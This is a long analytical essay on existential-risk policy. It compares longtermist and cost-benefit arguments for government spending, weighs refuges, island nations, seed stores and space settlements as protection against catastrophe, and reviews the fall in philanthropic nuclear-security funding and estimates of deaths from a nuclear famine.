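Shulman and Thornley think governments can't base their policy on the longtermist argument, partly because many people deny that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They also think the argument would justify too much. A government that accepted it would have reason to fund the $400 billion programme, but also to do almost anything else that made existential catastrophe slightly less likely. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund more protection. It might regulate new technology so cautiously that people missed out on cures.

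They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also think it would be wrong for a government to impose it. Cost-benefit analysis mostly avoids the problem because it is based on what citizens are willing to pay, so the policies it supports rarely require much more of them than is in their own interest.

Ord disputed much of this in an exchange with Thornley. He argued that elected leaders may appeal to ideals and persuade the public of things it hasn't yet recognized, as some did in ending slavery. He also denied that longtermism has to demand too much, since someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. He doubted that any serious longtermist supported the extreme policy.

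Thornley replied that he and Shulman object to governments going far beyond what the present generation is willing to pay, not to people campaigning for future generations. He added that a government can't use longtermist arguments with built-in limits to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. It can do so with cost-benefit analysis, which is a real advantage. Ord's suggestion of spending 1% of GDP also sets a limit, but includes no reason for stopping there. The $400 billion programme would cost about 0.2% of US GDP a year.

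### How long the two policies would agree

Shulman and Thornley expect an ordinary cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. AI safety research and early detection of pandemics are among the cheapest ways to protect people alive now, and longtermists also rank them highly. A longtermist government would spend a smaller share of its money on reducing nuclear risk and a larger share on pure longtermist goods such as refuges. It would also spend more overall, but Shulman and Thornley think the extra spending would achieve little.

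Protective measures partly replace each other, so each removes less risk when others are already in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes existential. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second after the first would remove only 0.25.

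This example makes diminishing returns plausible but doesn't show how quickly returns diminish. Shulman and Thornley also claim that measures too expensive for a cost-benefit policy do much less to reduce existential risk. They illustrate this claim with a graph, but say that each measure's position on it is provisional.

Even if they are right, "almost as much" can leave a huge disagreement about the value of the difference. Suppose a cost-benefit policy cuts existential risk from 1% to 0.3%, and a longtermist policy cuts it to 0.2%. The cost-benefit policy achieves seven eighths of the longtermist policy's reduction. But on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, the other 0.1 percentage points are worth 10^13 expected lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. Someone who accepts that estimate would still want governments to pay almost any price for the extra reduction.

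The agreement would therefore weaken once governments had paid for the cheapest measures. Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit now to staying within the limits of cost-benefit analysis, even after governments have funded everything it supports. Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to pay more for the sake of future people, and governments could then spend that money. Without such a commitment, other people might fear that longtermists would go too far, and might exclude longtermists from politics altogether. The commitment makes political sense, but it would require strong longtermists to give up something enormously valuable by their own theory.

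In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) had already looked for ways to motivate prevention without mentioning the far future. He accepts the far-future argument but doubts that it moves many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year, so they valued saving one life now as much as saving about 87 lives then.

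Baum suggests appealing to what people already want. Almost every known catastrophe could happen soon, so preventing it helps people alive today. Many measures also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe, such as efficient buildings that save their owners money and better public health systems that help in ordinary outbreaks. He concludes that people could reduce "probably a large majority" of the risk for such reasons, although he hasn't measured that share and recommends that others try.

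Baum's exceptions suggest where the agreement might end. They are measures that he thinks only far-future benefits might justify, such as giving up a dangerous technology that could cure diseases, or keeping island nations under permanent blockade in case of a pandemic. Another is immediate nuclear disarmament, if it made a global catastrophe less likely but led to more small wars. This is the kind of trade that worries critics of longtermism, because people would die in the small wars to reduce the risk of a much larger disaster.

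### Whether the numbers hold up

Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger on Ord's figures for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

If the risk is the same every decade, it is 1.85% over ten years. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

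The three figures measure different things. Ord's AI and pandemic figures are for existential catastrophes, and an AI takeover could permanently end humanity's prospects without killing 5 billion people. His nuclear figure is for full-scale war, which might also kill fewer than 5 billion. The AI estimate is the most speculative, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, and it makes up more than half the total. Without it, the risk per decade is about 0.8%.

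The argument still holds despite these doubts, because the programme only has to remove a small part of the risk. It breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 3% of the estimated total. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

The evidence for the assumed 0.1 percentage point cut in risk is weaker. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it. A better case would estimate separately what each measure costs and how much risk it removes.

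Separate estimates would also show where spending should stop. Ord pointed out that a programme can be worth its total cost even if parts of it are not worth theirs. Suppose the first $200 billion reduces the risk by 0.09 percentage points and the second $200 billion reduces it by 0.01. The first half is worth $581 billion, but the second is worth only $65 billion, so the government should cancel the second half. Thornley answered that each measure might be worth its cost on less cautious assumptions. If the whole programme reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, split in the same proportions, the second half would be worth $323 billion and the government should keep it.

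Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used an economic model to study when a purely selfish case for prevention fails. His baseline is a 1% risk that AI kills everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Spending nothing is best if, roughly:

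effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake < 1

The value of the lives at stake is the expected loss from the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3, and people who care only about themselves should spend nothing.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, including an extinction risk anywhere between 0 and 2%, so they aren't the odds that spending is worthwhile. But in the model, the selfish case for spending can fail completely if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

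*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that halving all extinction risks that humans cause or contribute to over the next century would bring benefits worth 18.8–26.2% of world income a year. Unlike Jones, it counts every generation equally over the next 1.6 million years. Even so, the gain is at most about 50 extra years of expected human survival, which matches Thorstad's result that halving one century's risk adds half a century, however long humanity might otherwise last.

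The article's money figures are unreliable. It gives the total benefit as $1,315–1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582–4,988 trillion in another. It also proposes valuing each extra year of survival at one year of world income, so its main estimate of 35 to 49 extra years, spread over a century, would be worth 35–49% of world income a year, about twice the published share. Discount rates above 0.0001% make some of its results negative, so it can't be used to check a calculation that discounts at 7%. It doesn't estimate the cost of halving the risk.

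### Deaths outside the United States

Cutting the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. Fewer than 4% of those lives are American, and the $646 billion figure excludes the rest. Shulman and Thornley treat foreign lives as a further reason to act and a reason for other countries to share the cost.

Smaller countries would have much less reason to act alone. Ord noted that the United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States and that its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, or roughly $2.5 million. By the same method, the programme would be worth only about $47 billion to Britain. Thornley answered that countries could act together. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would benefit. Thornley agreed, but took some hope from the Montreal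 Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. By one account, it was worthwhile for the United States alone and became more so as others joined.

Counting only citizens can also justify terrible acts. In Häggström's example, a lunatic in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity, which is an expected loss of 330 American lives. A president who counted only American lives would give no weight to the deaths of 84 million Germans, so bombing Germany to stop him could seem justified. Shulman and Thornley propose nothing like this, and including foreigners reverses the result, because the expected loss worldwide is 8,000 lives, far fewer than the bombing would kill.

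### Which criticisms this answers

Torres and Crary object to counting people who never exist as a loss. The cost-benefit argument doesn't count them, so their objection gives governments no reason to reject the programme. The argument also gives mass catastrophes substantial weight, because if only deaths count, a disaster that kills 5 billion people is more than 60% as bad as one that kills all 8 billion. But a longtermist could support the programme to protect people alive now and still think that those people's deaths matter very little compared with the loss of the future.

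The complaint about diverted money also still applies. If the programme saves 5 million lives worldwide, each costs $80,000, or $16,000 if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points. Saving a life through charities that GiveWell recommends costs about $5,000, according to a comment on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. Donors who want to save as many present lives as possible might therefore do better to fund those charities, at least until the charities can't use more money at that price. The case is different for the US government, since much of the money might otherwise go to transport or environmental rules that save American lives at a higher cost.

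Crary would also reject the method, because it adds up well-being and leaves out how some people came to be poor. Willingness to pay depends on income, so governments in poorer countries usually put a lower value on a statistical life. If each country used its own figure, a shared programme would count an American death as a greater loss than a death in Malawi. Beckstead's dissertation reached a similar conclusion on the grounds that people in rich countries have more influence on the future, and Torres objected to that conclusion.

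## Measures that prevent extinction but save few lives

Most of the programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would both protect people alive now and reduce existential risk. They treat separately "pure longtermist goods", which would improve humanity's long-run prospects but do little for the present generation. Their main example is the refuge, a protected and supplied place meant to keep a small group alive through a catastrophe so that it can rebuild. Someone who counts only present lives would rarely pay for a refuge, but someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers might pay almost anything for one that worked.

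### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: something starts causing damage, the damage grows into a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention stops the damage from starting, response contains it before it becomes global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. For an engineered pathogen, prevention includes safer laboratories, response includes early detection and quarantine, and resilience includes refuges.

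With invented probabilities for the three stages, the risk of extinction is:

10% × 10% × 1% = 0.01%

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the result. The online reference entry *Defense in depth* explains that this holds however large or small the probability was. A refuge that halves the last probability therefore reduces extinction risk as much as a laboratory rule that halves the first.

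For people alive now, the laboratory rule is much better, because it also stops outbreaks that would have killed millions and left survivors. The refuge makes no difference to those outbreaks. Some resilience measures, such as storing enough food for a whole country, save many lives, but a refuge protects only the people inside.

### A refuge and a stock of respirators

Imagine that a government can afford only one of two projects. One is a refuge for 10,000 people, as protection against a plague that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone else. The other is a stock of respirators that would halve the deaths in a different pandemic, which has a 1% chance of killing a billion people. If the refuge's occupants would manage to rebuild civilization half the time, the benefits are:

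refuge, lives: 0.1% × 10,000 = 10

refuge, existential risk: 0.1% × 50% = 0.05 percentage points

respirators, lives: 1% × 1 billion × 50% = 5 million

The respirators may leave extinction risk unchanged, since a pandemic that kills a billion people would leave 7 billion alive. If only present lives count, the respirators are 500,000 times better than the refuge. But on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10^16 future lives, the refuge's 0.05-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk saves an expected 5 trillion lives, which makes it a million times better than the respirators.

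The refuge's advantage is much less secure if the future is likely to be short. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, as in the earlier example with 32 billion expected future lives, a 0.05-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth 16 million lives, assuming the survivors recover at once. But a population of 10,000 growing by 1% a year would take almost 1,400 years to reach 8 billion. If the 20% risk lasted throughout, the refuge would be worth only about a million lives, and the respirators would be better even for someone who counts future people. This case is pessimistic because a small farming society would probably face less danger from its own technology than we do.

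The respirators might also help the long-run future. They would help it as much as the refuge would if halving the deaths in the pandemic made permanent collapse 5 percentage points less likely (1% × 5% is also 0.05 points). That is a large effect for a disaster that kills an eighth of humanity. But respirators might also help some people survive the worse plague, so the stock could provide part of the refuge's benefit.

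### Bunkers and submarines

A refuge against a fast plague has to be occupied before anyone knows about the plague, because people who arrive later could bring the disease in. The philosopher Karim Jebari therefore proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are permanently occupied. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a refuge with as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Rodriguez's best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere below 8,000 to 80,000 survivors, but she was considering people who had made no preparations.

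Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, favour refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface, which would protect their occupants from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors outside. Such refuges would be hard to build because they would need a way to make food without sunlight, perhaps by chemical synthesis, and a way to get rid of waste heat, for instance by being near running groundwater or in ice. Nuclear submarines already solve some of these problems. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, argue that converting submarines would be a very cost-effective way to build refuges, since they can supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years, though Turchin and Green are less sure about food.

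Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that building more refuges would achieve much. He points out that a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when nobody else could. He reviewed the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found that most fail at least one of the last two conditions.

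| Catastrophe | Why a refuge would add little |
|---|---|
| Hostile AI, runaway nanotechnology | The occupants would probably die too |
| Earthquakes, hurricanes | Plenty of other people would survive |
| Climate change, a nearby supernova | The damage outside would last too long |
| Nuclear winter, supervolcano, asteroid | Other survivors would have far more food |
| Social collapse after a pandemic or war | Other survivors would have most of the skills and tools |

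Two cases remain in which shelter occupants might be the only survivors. One is a nuclear weapon built with cobalt to spread long-lasting radiation. The cobalt's radioactivity would halve about every five years, so it would take over 50 years to fall to a thousandth of its initial level, while most existing shelters hold at most about a year's food. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and it probably couldn't spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone.

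The other case is a pathogen engineered to kill all humans. Even then, people outside the refuge might survive. Beckstead lists several groups with unusually good chances, including submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers have room for more than the country's whole population and hold food for four and a half months. But submarine crews and bunker staff have often been all or mostly male, and isolated peoples might never choose to build an industrial society. Beckstead thinks the strongest argument for a refuge in this case is that its occupants would already know modern science, although that wouldn't guarantee success.

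Refuges might also help after a famine or a social collapse, by isolating one group from any fighting or by keeping people, food and tools together. But a group of survivalists, or anyone who seized a grain store and defended it, could do the same. Beckstead conjectures that biosecurity, nuclear security and better ways to increase food production in a crisis would do more than refuges to prevent a permanent collapse.

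His analysis covers only single catastrophes, because he considers it very unlikely that several independent disasters would coincide. This is a large gap, as he acknowledges, because one disaster can cause another. A refuge might be unnecessary after a nuclear war alone but vital if someone released a biological weapon during the famine that followed.

### Islands

Island nations could serve as much larger refuges. They already have farms, hospitals, schools and governments, and they could close their borders during a pandemic. If Australia and New Zealand, with about 32 million people, could keep out the plague in the earlier comparison, they would save 32,000 lives in expectation instead of 10. Recovery would also be much more likely than with 10,000 people in a bunker. The case for an island refuge therefore depends much less on longtermism, and its residents have selfish reasons to pay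 for it.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states, each with over 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each state in nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. These rankings depend on which factors the researchers chose and how they weighted them, but a later ranking with 14 factors, which Newswise summarized, had the same top three, followed by Japan and Cuba.

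COVID-19 provided a partial test. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, report that islands did relatively well. China and Western Australia also kept infections low for most of the first two years by isolating themselves, so being an island nation wasn't essential. But COVID-19 kills only a small share of the people it infects, and governments had weeks to react. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* warns that even well-organized governments should assume a fairly high chance of closing the border too late or failing to keep it closed.

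Boyd and Wilson examined which of 38 island nations could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day in a nuclear winter, after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Only five could: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. In their preliminary figures, Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another 4 million. That amount of soot is close to a worst case, and scientists still dispute the climate models.

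Even with enough food, New Zealand could lose its industry, because it imports fuel and many machine parts. Without trade, tractors, milk tankers and power stations would gradually stop working, and Boyd and Wilson think the country could end up farming at an eighteenth-century level. They direct this argument at Ord, who was more hopeful about New Zealand. Their remedies include planning publicly for a loss of trade and running simulations to find weak points, both of which would also help in lesser emergencies.

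*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places could best withstand nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity or computer networks. It finds no place that could withstand them all. Australia does best, though it would still need trade, and its alliance with the United States might make it a target. The features that protect a country from one danger can expose it to another. Remote islands, for example, are easy to isolate, but many have volcanoes, low-lying coasts and little industry.

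This isn't fully independent support for Boyd and Wilson, because Boyd co-wrote the review and it draws on their work. Jehn and colleagues also counted a factor if even one source linked it to resilience, and they describe their choice of countries as illustrative rather than a definitive ranking. Planners still have good reason to prepare several different places instead of relying on one.

### Stores of seeds and knowledge

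A seed store keeps samples of many crops in cold, dry conditions so that farmers can replace varieties they have lost. It could be useful in a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues report that in a severe one, most countries would have no crop varieties within their borders that could cope with the cold. If ships could still deliver seeds, a store of hardy varieties could save many people alive at the time. Without shipping, it would help only survivors who could reach it, and perhaps their descendants.

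Such a store could easily fail. Seeds gradually lose the ability to germinate, so someone has to grow fresh ones every few decades. A remote vault is safe from bombs and looters, but survivors on another continent might be unable to reach it or not know it exists. A few thousand seeds of each variety would take several harvests to multiply into enough for a whole region, and people would need other food in the meantime. Many small stores in farming areas would avoid some of these problems, though each would be easier to destroy.

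Stores of knowledge are meant to speed recovery after a catastrophe, so they save hardly anyone during it. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* suggests combining an island refuge with extremely long-lasting data storage. But the world already has millions of libraries, as Rodriguez notes, and most catastrophes would leave many of them standing. A special archive would matter mainly if the libraries were destroyed, or if it held practical instructions that ordinary books leave out.

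Hanson objects that knowledge from an industrial society would be of little use to a very small group. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, he argues that 100 people couldn't support industry and perhaps not even farming, so they would have to start by hunting and gathering. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe things they couldn't make. He suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. An archive could start with clean water and crop rotation and leave electronics until much later, but it would then have to survive for centuries in a language people could still read.

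### Settlements off Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be the most isolated refuge. A pandemic, nuclear winter or asteroid impact on Earth wouldn't affect it directly. Bostrom expects existential risk to fall once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies, and Elon Musk has proposed moving a million people to Mars, partly as a backup for humanity. In a catastrophe on Earth, such a settlement would save only the people already living there.

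To be a refuge, a Mars settlement would have to survive without deliveries from Earth. The settlers would need to make their own air, food, medicines, spacesuits and computer chips, and to repair the factories that made them. A settlement that could not make one of these would last only until its stocks ran out. This is much harder than getting people to Mars, so a settlement could be large for a long time without reducing extinction risk.

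Even after a nuclear war, survivors on Earth would have advantages over settlers in space, including breathable air, liquid water and millions of abandoned buildings full of tools. For almost any catastrophe that leaves Earth more habitable than Mars, a bunker on Earth could protect as many people as a space settlement for far less money. A space settlement would be better in the rare cases where every place on Earth became deadly for decades. It might not help against a hostile AI, which could probably follow the settlers.

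Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of refuges by adding them to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons. This makes sense if the refuge needs only a small change to the mission. But scientists and tourists would want regular deliveries and a way home, so a mission planned for them would rarely produce a settlement that could survive without Earth.

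### Who gets a place and who pays

Somebody would have to decide who lives in a refuge. Governments have tended to protect their own officials first. During the Cold War, the United States secretly built a bunker for members of Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, and Beckstead describes a network of others for keeping the government running. Private companies sell places to people who can afford them. Neither method is likely to select the farmers and hunters whom Hanson recommends, or a balanced group of young adults.

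A lottery among qualified volunteers would be fairer. It might attract fewer applicants than expected, because people in a permanently occupied refuge would live underground, cut off from friends and family, in case of a disaster that will probably never happen. Crews could take turns, as they do on submarines, and each new crew would quarantine before going in.

Another objection is that people with a safe place to hide may do less to prevent the disaster. The refuge in the earlier comparison halves the long-run risk from the plague, so complacency would cancel that benefit if it doubled the chance of the plague from 0.1% to 0.2%, which seems unlikely. But the plague would kill 8 billion people, so raising its chance by only about one in 800 million would cancel out the 10 present lives the refuge saves. A government could therefore build a refuge that was good for the long-run future but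 slightly bad for its own citizens.

A refuge for 10,000 people would hardly make the general public feel safe, so the greatest danger is that leaders who expect a place in it may do less to prevent a catastrophe. A government could reduce this danger by refusing places to anyone who controls nuclear weapons or licenses dangerous research. It could also require that money for refuges not be taken from the prevention budget.

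The complaint about public money is harder to answer. Counting only lives saved, at $7 million per life, the 10,000-person refuge is worth $70 million, or $7,000 per place. A self-sufficient bunker would probably cost more. Any spending above $70 million would tax everybody to protect a few people and a future that many taxpayers don't believe they owe anything.

Shulman and Thornley answer that governments should fund refuges, but only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. They extend ordinary cost-benefit analysis to include altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as those to wild animals, foreigners or future generations. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when something they care about morally is damaged, and that regulators should count this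 loss.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Over ten years, that is $1.65 million for each of the refuge's 10,000 places, more than 200 times what the lives alone would justify. Shulman and Thornley say this spending would be enough to build extensive refuges, and they expect spending beyond that to reduce existential risk by much less.

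The $5 is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic that longtermists could persuade people to pay, partly because many more people side with Parfit when researchers remind them of the long-term future. However, survey respondents don't have to pay anything when they answer, and Coleman and colleagues found that Americans rank preventing extinction below several other social priorities.

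Average willingness to pay can also hide wide disagreement. If one citizen in ten would pay $50 and the rest would pay nothing, the average is $5, and a tax of $5 each would take money from nine people out of ten for something they wouldn't choose to pay for. Governments do the same when they fund opera houses or nature reserves, so this isn't a special injustice. But the method limits the total burden without ensuring that each taxpayer consents.

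Willingness to pay also doesn't determine which measures to fund. Shulman and Thornley believe refuges would significantly reduce existential risk, whereas Beckstead thinks existing shelters, submarines and isolated peoples already provide much of the benefit. If he is right, citizens who want to protect the distant future should spend their $5 on something else, such as preparing Australia and New Zealand for a long period without trade. That would also protect 32 million people alive now.

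## How the ranking affected work on nuclear war, food supply and climate

Nuclear war, a worldwide harvest failure and extreme climate change could each kill vast numbers of people but leave survivors. If the ranking has drawn money and attention away from such catastrophes, the people working on these three dangers should have lost some of both. Grant data can show what they lost but not why, because funders that leave a field may not state their real reason, and funders that never entered it usually give none.

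### Why a longtermist budget favours AI and pandemics

Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 3% chance of an existential pandemic illustrate how the ranking changes a budget. Suppose the war would kill 5 billion people and the pandemic would kill everyone.

| Danger | Expected deaths among people now alive | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% × 5 billion = 250 million | 0.1% |
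| Engineered pandemic | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million | 3% |

Someone who counts only present deaths has about equal reason to prevent a nuclear war or the pandemic. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk has 30 times as much reason to prevent the pandemic as the war, and 100 times as much to prevent an AI catastrophe, whose probability Ord puts at 10%. That person should fund nuclear work ahead of pandemic work only if a dollar removes a share of the nuclear risk more than 30 times as large as the share of the pandemic risk it would remove.

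The gap between the war and the pandemic is smaller if the war would do lasting damage even after a recovery. If it left later civilization 5% worse, its expected long-run loss would rise from 0.1% of the future to about 0.35%, and the pandemic would be only about nine times as important.

80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, publishes a well-known ranking of world problems. In the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January, power-seeking AI came first, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict was fifth and climate change was ninth and last. The charity has had AI and pandemics at the top since 2016.

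Nuclear weapons no longer have their own entry on 80,000 Hours' problem list. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that they now come under great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers. 80,000 Hours presented the change as tidying up, and its *nuclear weapons problem profile* still encourages people to look for neglected opportunities in the field. But someone who skims the list for a career will no longer see nuclear weapons on it.

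80,000 Hours ranks factory farming and wild animal suffering above climate change, though neither threatens human survival, so its list isn't ordered by extinction risk alone. Someone who cared only about the next 30 years could accept three of its reasons for putting AI first: the speed of progress, the small number of people working on the risks (fewer than 10,000), and AI's likely effect on every other problem.

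### The fall in nuclear funding

The clearest loss of money was in nuclear security. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in the post *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* that philanthropic funding for the field fell from $50 million to $30 million a year when the MacArthur Foundation, its largest funder, withdrew.

A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists annual totals that it credits to the Peace and Security Funding Map:

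| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding had already dropped by 60% from its 2018 peak when MacArthur announced in early 2021 that it would wind down its programme. A few large grants can distort a single year's total, so comparing with the peak may exaggerate the fall. Funding averaged about $52 million a year over the six years, close to Todd's starting figure.

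MacArthur had bet on the ambitious goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the foundation's board saw evidence that its grantees were having an impact in many areas, but decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. The foundation told Inside Philanthropy, for *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, that each of its "big bets" had a time limit and a midpoint review.

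People in the field have offered other explanations for MacArthur's exit. One commenter on Todd's post thought the bet was badly timed, partly because the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. The commenter also understood that MacArthur ultimately left the whole field because of internal politics and shifting priorities rather than doubts about impact. Another commenter had heard a minority of experts defend the exit by arguing that the grants had achieved too little.

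None of these explanations involves longtermism. *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, another Inside Philanthropy article, lists MacArthur's climate programme as ending in 2026, three years after its nuclear programme closed. MacArthur ended its criminal justice work between those dates, which a foundation moving its money towards extinction risks would have had little reason to do.

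The ranking may have had more influence on whether other funders replaced the lost money. According to Todd, the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by FTX, planned to give nuclear security about $10 million a year, which would have covered half the loss. FTX's collapse ended that plan. Open Philanthropy, the other obvious candidate to fill the gap, had raised its standard for grants and decided to focus on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and had hired two nuclear grantmakers, was left with about $500,000 to give in 2023.

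Open Philanthropy's decision is the best evidence that extinction-centred priorities cost the field money. Open Philanthropy had far more than $20 million a year to give, and it chose AI and pandemics, the two dangers that Ord's estimates of existential risk would favour. But Todd doesn't say that extinction was the deciding reason, and he isn't sure the decision was a mistake. Open Philanthropy may have thought that this work would also save more people alive today.

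Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) meant its work on global catastrophes to cover both extinction and lesser disasters, for reasons Beckstead set out in a 2015 GiveWell post, though he had always allowed that AI might be an exception. He added that the approach might change substantially if he and his colleagues came to see the long-run risk from lesser disasters as small. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind about that risk, or it may have kept the dual focus and decided that nuclear grants were a poor way to pursue it.

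Other estimates of the gap are lower. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's exit to leave a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, once new funders such as Longview were counted. She made this estimate five months before FTX collapsed. She also argued that filling the gap wouldn't be enough, because the field was already highly neglected before MacArthur left.

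Some of the money has since come back, partly from people who care about the long run. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation (2026) announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants to 20 organisations. Eight of the grants, worth just under $3 million in total, came out of a consortium whose core members include Longview and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Both organisations have close links to effective altruism. One of the eight grants is for an open-access model of all the consequences of a nuclear war.

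Longtermist donors may also change which nuclear work gets funded. A terrorist with stolen uranium could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city but would hardly threaten civilization, whereas a war between the United States and Russia could. The commenter who described MacArthur's internal politics saw the foundation's exit as a chance to return the field's focus from non-proliferation to war between great powers. Several of the consortium's grants are for limiting escalation after someone has used a nuclear weapon. This work could save billions of people alive today, so people who reject longtermism can support it too. But the field could recover its whole budget and still do less work on the threat of a single terrorist bomb.

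All these sums are small compared with what governments spend. 80,000 Hours has guessed that total spending on reducing nuclear risk is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, so a loss of $20 million is 0.2% to 2% of the total. That share understates the loss, because governments rarely pay outsiders to lobby against their own nuclear policies. Todd thinks some of this work can only be funded by philanthropy.

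### How many people a nuclear famine would kill

In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Soot that rose above the rain clouds could stay there for years, and the resulting nuclear winter would ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, close to everyone on Earth.

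In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to produce one of the most cited estimates of famine deaths after a nuclear war. In their worst case, the United States and Russia use 4,400 weapons, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere, and more than 5 billion people could starve. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion. Rodriguez had earlier put the expected famine deaths from a US–Russian war at 5.5 billion, while Shulman has defended a lower figure. Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us* quotes a medical journal editorial that gives 5 to 6 billion. These high figures draw largely on the same line of climate research, so they aren't independent.

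The death toll depends heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little would get there to cause a nuclear winter. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. The toll also depends on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food. If trade continued and people ate more of the grain they now feed to animals, many more would live. If governments collapsed, even stored food might not reach anyone.

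A commenter on the *nuclear weapons safety and security career review* calls 150 million tonnes of soot pessimistic, and notes that this is only 1% of what one study attributes to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The commenter puts the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Ord's estimate of 0.1% per century is about 1.7 million times higher, though it also includes unrecoverable collapse. The commenter's figure is too low to believe, because the chance that scientists have overlooked something important about nuclear war must be greater than 6 in a trillion.

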